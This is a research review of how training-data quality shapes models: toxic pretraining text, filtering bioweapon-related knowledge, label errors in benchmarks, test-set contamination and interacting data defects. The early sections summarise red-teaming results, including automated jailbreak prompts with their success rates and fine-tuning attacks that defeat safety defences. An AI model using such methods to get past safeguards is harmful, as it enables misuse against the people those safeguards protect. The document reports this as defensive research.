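Without treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With any treatment, it was less toxic. The advantage looks smaller when the models are compared at equal loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give about the same loss (2.85 and 2.88), but the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering gives the clearest gain because it lowers toxicity on both sets with almost no extra loss.

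Li and colleagues also found the benefit, previously seen with steering, when they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. After this training, the clean model scored 38.9 for toxicity on ToxiGen, and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, at 39.3 against 37.6. Toxicity after treatment was lowest with around 10% to 15% 4chan text and rose again beyond that.

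The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

Li and colleagues explain the result by the way a network stores concepts. It has far more concepts than internal dimensions, so their directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one also disturbs others. They measure the overlap of concept *i* as

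*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another. In a tiny transformer that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as its share of the training data grew. In Olmo-1B, classifiers could read toxicity from the attention heads slightly more accurately after training with 25% 4chan text, and more heads specialised in it. A model that has seen little abuse may store toxicity in a direction that it shares with harmless subjects, which makes it costly to suppress.

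The experiment covers one small model and one extreme forum. The advantage also depends on keeping the steering in place. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can leave out the steering and use the more toxic model.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Removing data worked much better for text that ordinary quality filters would keep. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted language models that lack knowledge useful for building biological weapons, even after someone downloads and retrains them. Much of the relevant text is accurate, well-written science, so it is poor data only for this purpose.

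Their filter has two stages. The first picks out documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical terms, and a small text classifier then selects which of these to remove. About 8% of the pretraining documents reached the second stage, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document picked out in the first stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

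To measure the effect safely, O'Brien and colleagues used questions on related biology that is not itself dangerous. A model can score above chance on the usual multiple-choice version of this test without knowing the biology, since the longest of the four answers is correct 46% of the time. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version that scored each answer separately, without showing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

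The effect of filtering also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter targets, and the models still had far less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

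A model trained on data with dangerous information filtered out can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, models trained on filtered and unfiltered data both did well. Adding circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, stopped models from using these passages, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages defeated every defence. Training on documents rewritten with deliberate errors, instead of removing the true information, did not help and often raised scores on the biology test, perhaps because even false text made the models familiar with the subject.

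These models were small, had no instruction tuning and were tested only on factual questions, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a model could help with practical laboratory work. The resistance is also limited, because an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. However, O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text on truly dangerous subjects to be hard to collect.

### Why knowledge and conduct may respond differently

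Filtering out toxic text has not given the same protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Pratyush Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text, and a few examples in the prompt could still draw out bad behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special facts. A model can piece the behaviour together from arguments in novels, angry reviews and ordinary vocabulary, and no filter can remove all of those. A laboratory method requires a long sequence of exact details that appear in only a few documents. Without those documents, the model cannot reconstruct the method, just as a table with no one-year contracts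 contains no information about the customers who hold them.

The fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples and largely reversed the change with fewer than 200, which is plausible if fine-tuning mostly selects among characters that the model learned in pretraining. By contrast, training on hundreds of millions of tokens did not fully teach the filtered models the missing biology, because it had to supply facts the models lacked.

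If the explanation is right, developers should filter out dangerous facts but may do better to keep some offensive text and train the model not to imitate it. There is less evidence for keeping offensive text, and it comes mainly from models with about a billion parameters. The two groups also used different training data and attacks. A direct test of the explanation would be to filter both toxic text and dangerous knowledge from one large model's training data, then use the same attacks to try to elicit each.

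## Errors found in real datasets and what follows in practice

Researchers who inject label errors often make 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. Audits of real datasets have found label error rates from almost zero to more than two thirds.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. The collections were too large to check every label by hand (one has 50 million sketches), so an algorithm called confident learning picked out suspicious labels, and people checked only those.

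Confident learning starts from a model's predicted probabilities for each example. The model must not have trained on that example, so the researchers used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The algorithm then estimates how often each recorded label goes with each true class. It counts a picture as a probable dog if the model gives "dog" at least as much probability as it gives, on average, to pictures labelled "dog". These counts yield an estimated noise rate ρ. In a set of *n* examples, the algorithm flags the ρ × *n* examples with the lowest margin,

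margin = P(recorded label) − highest P(any other label).

If a picture has the label "wolf" and the model gives 5% to "wolf" and 90% to "dog", the margin is −0.85.

Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a random sample of those flagged. Each worker chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it as the only correct one.

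| Collection | Content | Flagged labels that workers found wrong | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 20% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 26% | 5.9% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 19% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 54% | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 75% | 10.1% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.1% |
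| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.9% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 90% | 1.4% |

The algorithm flagged five times as many errors in CIFAR-10 as the workers confirmed. It also missed errors in ImageNet. Experts examined one unflagged picture from each of the 1,000 classes and found a problem with 16% of the labels, which would bring ImageNet's total error rate to about 20%. However, more than half of those pictures showed both the labelled object and another one. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly deserved a different single label, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an error.

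### How test errors can favour the wrong model

When a test set contains systematic errors, models that have learned to copy them get higher scores. For example, if 100 of 1,000 test labels are wrong and model A reproduces these errors more often than model B, A can score higher even if B predicts the true labels more often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 correctly labelled examples | 720 | 711 |
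| Matches the wrong label on the other 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Matches the true class on the other 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Measured accuracy | 78.0% | 73.1% |
| True accuracy | 73.0% | 77.1% |

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 pretrained ImageNet models. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking on the whole test set, because few labels were wrong. On the mislabelled pictures alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures in the test set rose from 2.9% to 9%.

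Northcutt and colleagues' method of selecting mislabelled pictures probably exaggerates the reversal. They included a picture only if workers preferred the alternative label suggested by a ResNet-50, which favours models that predict much like ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. The researchers also did not establish why larger networks reproduce more errors. The networks may have learned them from similar errors in the training labels, or engineers may have chosen designs that happened to score well on the faulty test.

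A team that can carefully label only some of its data should make sure the test labels are correct, even if the training labels are worse. A network can often learn the right pattern from noisy labels, but errors in the test labels can lead engineers to discard the better network.

### Audits of web text, program code and forecasting data

Collections that nobody has checked by hand can be far worse than these benchmarks. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, in *Quality at a Glance*, audited samples from 205 web text collections, each covering one language or language pair. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Quality was lowest for languages with little online text.

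Datasets for finding security holes in code have similar problems. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that 20% to 71% of the "vulnerable" labels in real-world datasets were wrong and that 17% to 99% of the examples were duplicates. Some labels are wrong because automatic labelling often marks all code changed by a security fix as vulnerable, even though programmers tend to change unrelated code at the same time.

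Forecasting benchmarks have faulty readings instead of wrong labels. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticise older ones for extreme outliers, long stretches of missing values and constant reuse of the same datasets. For their own benchmark, TIME, they gathered 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Software repaired the timestamps, then flagged series that were nearly constant, had too many gaps or were indistinguishable from random noise. The software replaced a reading with the previous reading only if it lay more than nine interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of nearby values) from the local median. This rule is much looser than the three-standard-deviation rule in the network-traffic study, and it keeps most genuine spikes.

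People made the final decisions because the same warning can mean different things. When the numbers of free spaces in several car parks rise and fall together, most of the series are redundant. Economic indicators also move together, but a forecaster should learn how they are linked. The screening makes scores more trustworthy, but a model that does well on TIME may still do poorly on a company's raw sensor data.

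### Defects that occur together

Real tables usually have several defects at once. Dapaah and Grabowski (2025), in *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, measured five of them in 374 tables used to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Each row describes a module of code, the features are measurements such as its size and complexity, and the label records whether anyone found a bug in it. The five defects were:

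- class imbalance
- class overlap, where buggy and sound modules have similar features
- irrelevant features
- attribute noise, which here means variation in the features that is unrelated to the label
- outliers

Even attribute noise, the rarest of the five defects, appeared alongside others in more than 93% of the tables. However, many cases were mild, and the average attribute-noise score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

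Dapaah and Grabowski trained five kinds of model on every table with default settings and scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of buggy modules found and the share of sound modules recognised. They then fitted a separate model that predicts this score by adding up one curve for each of the five defect measurements. The influence scores show how much each curve contributes to the predictions.

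| Defect | Multilayer perceptron | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| class imbalance | 34% | 24% | 31% |
| class overlap | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| attribute noise | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| outliers | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| irrelevant features | 11% | 27% | 23% |

The multilayer perceptron differed from the trees mainly in its response to irrelevant features. Its accuracy was stable until almost all the features were irrelevant and then declined moderately, while the trees' accuracy fell sharply. Its average accuracy was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.67 for the decision tree and 0.65 for the random forest. Default settings may explain some of that gap, since neural networks usually gain more from tuning than trees do. The percentages describe each model separately, so a model with 34% did not necessarily lose more accuracy than one with 24%.

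Most models began to perform worse at similar levels of each defect. For class imbalance, the threshold was a score of 0.65 to 0.70, which by the study's formula means about six sound modules for every buggy one. For overlap, it was about 0.20. Dapaah and Grabowski measure overlap by linking all the rows of a table into a network with the shortest possible total length and counting the links between a buggy and a sound module.

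These patterns are associations, as Dapaah and Grabowski acknowledge, and the defects are hard to separate. For example, Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, seemed to improve slightly at extreme imbalance, but this happened in tables with little attribute noise.

The overlap score also depends mathematically on class imbalance. If 5% of modules are buggy and the bugs are scattered at random, only about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the links would join the two classes. The table would score well below the overlap threshold even though nothing in it could predict a bug. A strongly unbalanced table therefore tends to look free of overlap, and the second model may attribute the harm to imbalance.

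The 374 tables are not independent either, because 23 of them come from one project, the search engine Elasticsearch. Experiments that add one defect at a time can identify causes, but they don't show how defects interact. To do both, researchers would have to add defects in known combinations to the same clean tables.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

A model trained on the test data can score well even if the rest of its training data is poor. An engineer comparing two training collections may then choose the worse one because it contains the test data.

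In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through the published descriptions of 22 general-purpose forecasting models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Copies of a dataset are hard to spot because they often have different names or units. For example, "Elecdemand" is part of "Australian Electricity Demand" with every value divided by 1,000.

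Meyer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Taha Aksu and colleagues that compared two versions of the forecaster Moirai, one of which had trained on a small part of the test data. That version's percentage error was 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones. The reduction averaged 34 points for the largest model and 4 for the smallest, which fits the finding that larger networks memorise more. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

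Related series can leak information too. In an experiment on public transport in Madrid, researchers trained one forecaster on bus, road and train traffic up to the start of the test period and another on the same series through the end of it. Neither was trained on metro data. On metro traffic, the second had an average error of 248, compared with 439 for the first, because its training data included traffic on the other services during the test period.

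Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect with share prices. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, in 2020. When the training data for the seven indices ran through 2020, the average error up to 1 May was 190 points, compared with 217 when the data stopped in December 2019. The advantage appeared in eight of ten runs, but it disappeared after the market crash at the start of the pandemic.

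Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, tried to detect overlap when a developer's documentation is incomplete. They briefly fine-tuned a forecaster on the suspect dataset. If the forecaster has seen the data before, its loss should fall quickly while its parameters hardly move. Because some datasets are easy to learn, they compared the result with four reference models that had no pretraining on time series.

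The method was tested using documented training sources for six forecasters and 137 datasets. According to these records, TimesFM 2.0 was trained on 12 of the datasets, Chronos and TiRex on 19 each, and Kairos on 117. The high figure for Kairos is less concerning because the 137 datasets include a public collection intended for pretraining.

The detector is weak, with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 where guessing gives 0.50. It classified 97% of the results on the new TIME datasets as clean, but Li and colleagues had set its threshold so high that it rarely flags any dataset. It is safer to test only on data recorded after the training data of every model in the comparison ends, as Meyer and colleagues propose.

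### Chest images in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. The systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) found 2,212 studies published between January and early October. Of these, 415 passed initial screening and 61 met the quality criteria for full review. The reviewers concluded that none of the models in these 61 was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

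Duplicate images were one problem. Developers merged public image collections, some of which already contained images from the others, and republished them under new names. Another team could then unknowingly train and test its network on scans of the same patient. A network that has memorised a patient's ribs or the markings on the film can give the right diagnosis without recognising the disease.

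The other problem was confounding, where the diagnosis is correlated with some unrelated difference between the images. A widely used set of X-rays without COVID-19 came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 images came mostly from adults. Suppose a test set has 500 images of children without COVID-19 and 500 of adults with it. A network that only recognises adult chests would score 100%. In an adult ward where one patient in ten has the disease, it would diagnose everyone with COVID-19 and be right 10% of the time.

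Such a collection can have correct labels and sharp images and score well on completeness, but its coverage is poor because it contains no healthy adults. Adding images from the same sources would not fix this, and a test set drawn from the same mixture would not reveal it. Testing the network on patients from another hospital, with and without the disease, would quickly expose the fault.

### What practitioners report

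*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, examines how such faults arise. They interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for areas such as health and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They call a data problem that causes a chain of further problems a "data cascade". These further problems often appear long after anyone could easily have fixed the original one. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade.

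In the European Union, data quality is also a legal duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and limited to what is necessary. The AI Act adds requirements for the training data of high-risk systems. According to Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, those requirements start in August 2026, though a proposal could postpone them. The two laws can conflict, because a developer who collects more personal details to make a dataset complete may collect more than the GDPR allows.

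Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. The most common problem was missing critical values (43%), followed by poor documentation (41%), privacy (37%), incorrect values (33%) and biased data (30%). About two thirds said they fill in missing values, and 68% gave model performance as a reason to work on data quality. Teams that took steps to represent groups fairly were more likely to report biased data (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues think that teams take these steps because they have noticed bias, so the correlation isn't evidence that the steps fail. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, who passed the survey on, and the sample overrepresents large companies.

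The 14 interviews in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) help explain why data defects persist in companies that know about them. The engineers who collect the data often don't know which columns matter to the model, so they can't tell which gaps are serious. The team that trains the model often can't find out who checked the data. One data scientist at a bank estimated that reconstructing the history of a single dataset would mean going through five teams and seven tools.

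Several participants said they would refuse a promising dataset of unknown origin, but one admitted that the team might try it anyway to see whether it helped. Correcting or deleting a record is also harder than the law implies. An engineer can remove a customer from the main table, but copies remain in older training sets and in features computed from them, and retraining the model may cost too much. Some teams traced where their data came from only after something went wrong or a regulator asked.

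## Experiments that compare several data types

Most experiments on training-data quality cover one type of data, and each uses its own noise rates, models and metrics. If one study finds a five-point loss on photographs and another finds a two-point loss on tables, that doesn't show that photographs are more vulnerable. A few researchers have tested several types of data with the same experimental design, which removes some of these differences.

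### Wrong labels in four types of data

In *AQuA* (2023), Goswami, Sanil and colleagues mislabelled 2%, 10% or 40% of the training examples in public datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They trained two or three networks for each data type and scored them by F1, weighted by class size. For each data type, the table gives the average drop in F1 points across datasets, noise rates and networks.

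| Data type | Datasets | Random errors | Class-dependent errors | Feature-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| images | 3 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| text | 2 | 9.0 | gain of 3.2 | 12.4 |
| tables | 6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| time series | 5 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

Tables seem to be the most robust data type under random errors, but their lead over time series depends on one dataset of whale calls, where scores fell by 19.5 points. Without it, time series lose 2.8 points, the same as tables. The whale scores are also unstable. When Goswami and colleagues ran label-cleaning software on the recordings without adding any errors, F1 fell from 68.2 to between 34.3 and 53.0.

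The effect of data errors varies more between datasets of the same type than between types. Random errors lowered the score by 9.6 points on the smallest table, which has about 1,000 rows on the condition of cars, and by 0.1 points on the largest, which has 284,000 card payments. The drop on the largest table was small partly because fraud is rare.

Removing suspicious examples made no significant difference to the scores, and Goswami and colleagues conclude from this that deep networks are inherently robust to label noise. But random label errors lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 11 points, so the cleaning software may only have recovered little of that loss.

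### Training time and warning signs

*On Data Quality and Speed of Training*, a 2023 workshop paper on images and text, measures how data quality affects training time. It covers label correctness, information density, input coverage and input resolution, with models ranging from small convolutional networks to the language models BERT and OPT. Poor data slowed training by a factor of 10 to 100.

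In theory, random label errors can cause slowdowns of that size, but only at high noise rates. With two heavily overlapping classes, a model needs ten times as many labels when 34% of them are flipped as when all are correct, and a hundred times as many when 45% are flipped. Audits of standard benchmarks usually find far fewer errors.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) looked for signs of bad data inside the network during training. Their three software engineering tasks were finding security holes in code, spotting duplicate bug reports, and predicting defects from measurements of the code. They trained each network 15 times on a clean version of the data and 15 times on versions with wrong labels, unbalanced classes or outdated examples. They recorded its weights and its gradients, which are the adjustments that each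 training step calculates.

In code, wrong labels had the clearest effect, and unusually small weights appeared in 83% of the runs that had them. In bug reports, outdated examples distorted the weights in 82% of runs, while wrong labels did so in only 13%. For the measurements of code, the paper's abstract reports exploding gradients, but its introduction reports the opposite problem, vanishing gradients.

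The runs with warning signs also performed worse. LineVul, a network for finding security holes, had an accuracy of 93.6% on clean data and 77.1% in runs whose only symptom was small weights. But Shah and colleagues picked those runs because something had visibly gone wrong, so the gap overstates the average effect of a defect. The results could help engineers who monitor training runs, but they can't be used to rank the data types by vulnerability, because each type had its own networks, task and list of symptoms.

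### Missing inputs against wrong inputs

Liu and Ma (2025), in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, compared missing and wrong inputs in language tasks and traffic-light control. For language, they trained a classifier on top of a frozen BERT model to do eight tasks. They hid each word of the training text with probability *p*, or replaced it with a random word, and left the labels correct. For traffic, a small network learned by trial and error to control the lights at a simulated junction, using a map of the road cells that held a vehicle. Liu and Ma hid each vehicle with probability *p*, or replaced the content of each cell with a random value.

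In both tasks, the score *S* under missing data followed the curve

*S* = *a*(1 − e^(−λ(1 − *p*))),

where *a* is a constant and λ sets how quickly additional data stop helping. The fitted λ was 3.5 for language and 7.5 for traffic. These values give the following shares of the clean-data score.

| Share of words or vehicles missing | Language tasks | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | over 99% |
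| 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 80% | 52% | 78% |

The first gaps in the data therefore reduce performance much less than the last ones. Liu and Ma interpret the larger λ to mean that traffic control is more sensitive to corruption. But their formula implies that it is less sensitive to missing data, unless nearly all the data are missing.

Traffic control was very sensitive to wrong inputs. The network beat a fixed timetable until about 80% of vehicles were missing, but fell behind it once noise exceeded 10%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the same percentage of noise creates more errors. For example, if 96 of a map's 960 cells hold a vehicle, hiding 10% of vehicles creates about 10 errors, while replacing 10% of cells with random values creates about 48, of which about 43 are vehicles that don't exist. Liu and Ma also added noise to the rewards from which the network learns,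 but hiding vehicles left the rewards intact.

Filling in missing data helped only when the estimates were accurate enough. With up to 40% of words missing, filling them in improved the language scores as long as no more than about 68% of the inserted words were wrong. The acceptable error rate was much lower for traffic data, where it is unknown which cells are missing a vehicle, so the filling method has to check every cell.

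Training on larger shares of the language datasets raised the scores, but models trained on incomplete text still scored lower than those trained on complete text. One likely reason is that sentences with hidden words differ systematically from the complete sentences in the test, and adding more incomplete sentences doesn't remove that difference. Extra rows can, however, outweigh random label errors. Liu and Ma could not go beyond the full size of the datasets, so they did not test whether a much larger collection would close the gap.

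In their 2024 preprint, Liu and Ma also proposed a general rule that about 30% of the data is critical and the other 70% matters little. They based it on one experiment in which they hid the far end of each 400-metre lane from the traffic network. Performance fell sharply only when the network could see less than about 120 metres, or 30% of the lane. This result is specific to junctions, because the vehicles closest to the lights matter most for the next change. In the 2025 version, they limit the rule to traffic signals and warn that the figure may not apply elsewhere.

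### Genetic sequences

Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, degraded one dataset of 5,869 simulated DNA fragments in many ways. Each fragment is 101 letters long, and the task is to tell which of three viruses it comes from. They trained four classifiers, including a neural network and a random forest, and tested them on 6,000 clean fragments.

When Karr and Ruane changed letters at random, accuracy fell steadily until about 75% of the letters were wrong. At that point, all four classifiers assigned almost every fragment to the same virus. Karr and Ruane do not explain the 75% figure and suggest that it is specific to their setting. It matches the threshold (*K* − 1)/*K* for random label errors, with *K* = 4 letters. At that rate, all four letters are equally likely, whatever the original was.

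When one class has cleaner data than the others, classifiers can wrongly assign examples from the other classes to it. Degrading the fragments of two viruses and leaving the third alone led the classifiers to assign more and more test fragments to the third, whichever virus that was.

A mixed experiment suggested that wrong labels disrupt the classifiers more than changed letters do, although the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment counted the test fragments on which three classifiers agreed, about 3,900 with little degradation. Mislabelling about 90% of the training fragments cut this count to 1,555. Changing 5% of the letters in about 90% of the fragments left it at 3,886, but changing 95% of the letters cut it to 1,746. Which kind of error appears more disruptive therefore depends on how many changed letters count as equivalent to one wrong label.

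The results are weak evidence about deep learning because the network had a single hidden neuron per layer, which reduces all the information about a fragment to one number. The network's accuracy on clean data was 76%, compared with 86% for the random forest.

### Why equal percentages are not equal doses

Any attempt to rank defects meets the same difficulty, because their amounts have no common unit. Where two classes overlap heavily, labels with 20% flipped carry 36% as much information as correct ones. Deleting 20% of the cells in a table with ten features puts a gap in 89% of the rows. Sensor noise at 10 decibels disturbs every reading, but typically by only about a third of the signal's standard deviation.

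He, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *From Data Quality to Model Quality*, ranked wrong labels as the most harmful of the image defects they tested and pixel noise as mild. They considered training sets with more than 20% wrong labels unusable. Their random pixel noise had a standard deviation of at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so stronger noise might have changed the ranking. Scattered black and white dots did great damage once they covered more than about 40% of the pixels. He and colleagues also trained every network until it fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, which makes label errors as harmful as possible.

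Theory offers a partial solution for labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson derive a factor α for each kind of corruption, so that *n* corrupted examples are worth at most α*n* clean ones. Flipping 20% of two-class labels gives an α of 0.6, and deleting 20% of the labels gives 0.8, so a missing label does less harm than a wrong one. If the same data have both defects, the factor is at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These factors are upper limits, whereas the 36% above is an estimate for a hard case. Their examples cover only labels, so the method gives no ready way to compare wrong labels with sensor noise. The quality score *Q* that Subramanyam and colleagues put into a scaling law covers more defects, but users have to choose its weights.

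### Three ways to rank defects

An experimenter can rank defects by their harm per unit of injected error, their harm at the rates found in practice, or the improvement per euro spent on repairs. A table of 10,000 customers, with error rates similar to those in real data but otherwise made-up numbers, shows how these rankings can differ.

| | Wrong labels | Missing values in a key column | Second spellings of a category |
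|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost per 1% of entries affected | 0.30 points | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| Share of entries affected | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy lost in total | 0.9 points | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Cost of repair | €10,000 | €8,000 | €500 |
| Accuracy gained per €1,000 | 0.09 points | 0.25 points | 1.0 point |

Wrong labels do the most damage per error, but missing values do the most damage overall in this table. The inconsistent spellings are the best place to start repairs because a short script can merge them. Fixing the labels would cost €10,000, since nobody knows which 300 are wrong and someone would have to check all 10,000 at €1 each.

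The first ranking is useful for researchers studying how networks respond to errors, while the second helps a company identify which defect is limiting its model's performance. The second ranking depends heavily on where the data come from. In business data, labels often record something directly observed, such as whether a sale went through, so they tend to be cleaner than features combined from several sources, according to *BoostClean* (2017). In medical images, where the label is a judgement, the reverse may be true.

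Better tools can change the third ranking. *TARS*, a system described in the survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), estimates how much checking each label would improve the model, so that people check only those that would help most. If such a tool picked out 600 labels that included 240 of the 300 wrong ones, checking them would cost €600 and recover 0.72 points. At 1.2 points per €1,000, wrong labels would move from last place to first.

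The example also assumes that harm grows linearly and that the benefits of repairs add up. Liu and Ma's fitted curves are far from linear. *CleanML* (2019) reports that, on real tables with several kinds of errors, repairing all of them did not always give a better model than repairing one. Repairing missing values or outliers in addition to another defect was the safest choice, because it often helped and never hurt in those tests.

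### Which comparisons of architectures hold up

Tuning, pretraining and dataset size can each change how much the same errors reduce a network's performance, and most comparisons of architectures vary at least one of them. Liu and Ma's language model was pretrained on books and encyclopedia articles, while their traffic network was trained from scratch. Qu and colleagues found that their pretrained transformer outperformed boosted trees, but the advantage could come from either the architecture or the pretraining.

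With noisy labels, tree-based models lose their advantage over neural networks when both are well tuned, and neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers consistently perform better.

Comparisons within one architecture are more trustworthy than comparisons between architectures. With the same data and the same errors, pretraining made vision transformers more accurate under label noise, and junk text harmed larger language models less than smaller ones. These results support using a pretrained or larger model when the data are poor, but they don't show that one family of networks is better than another.
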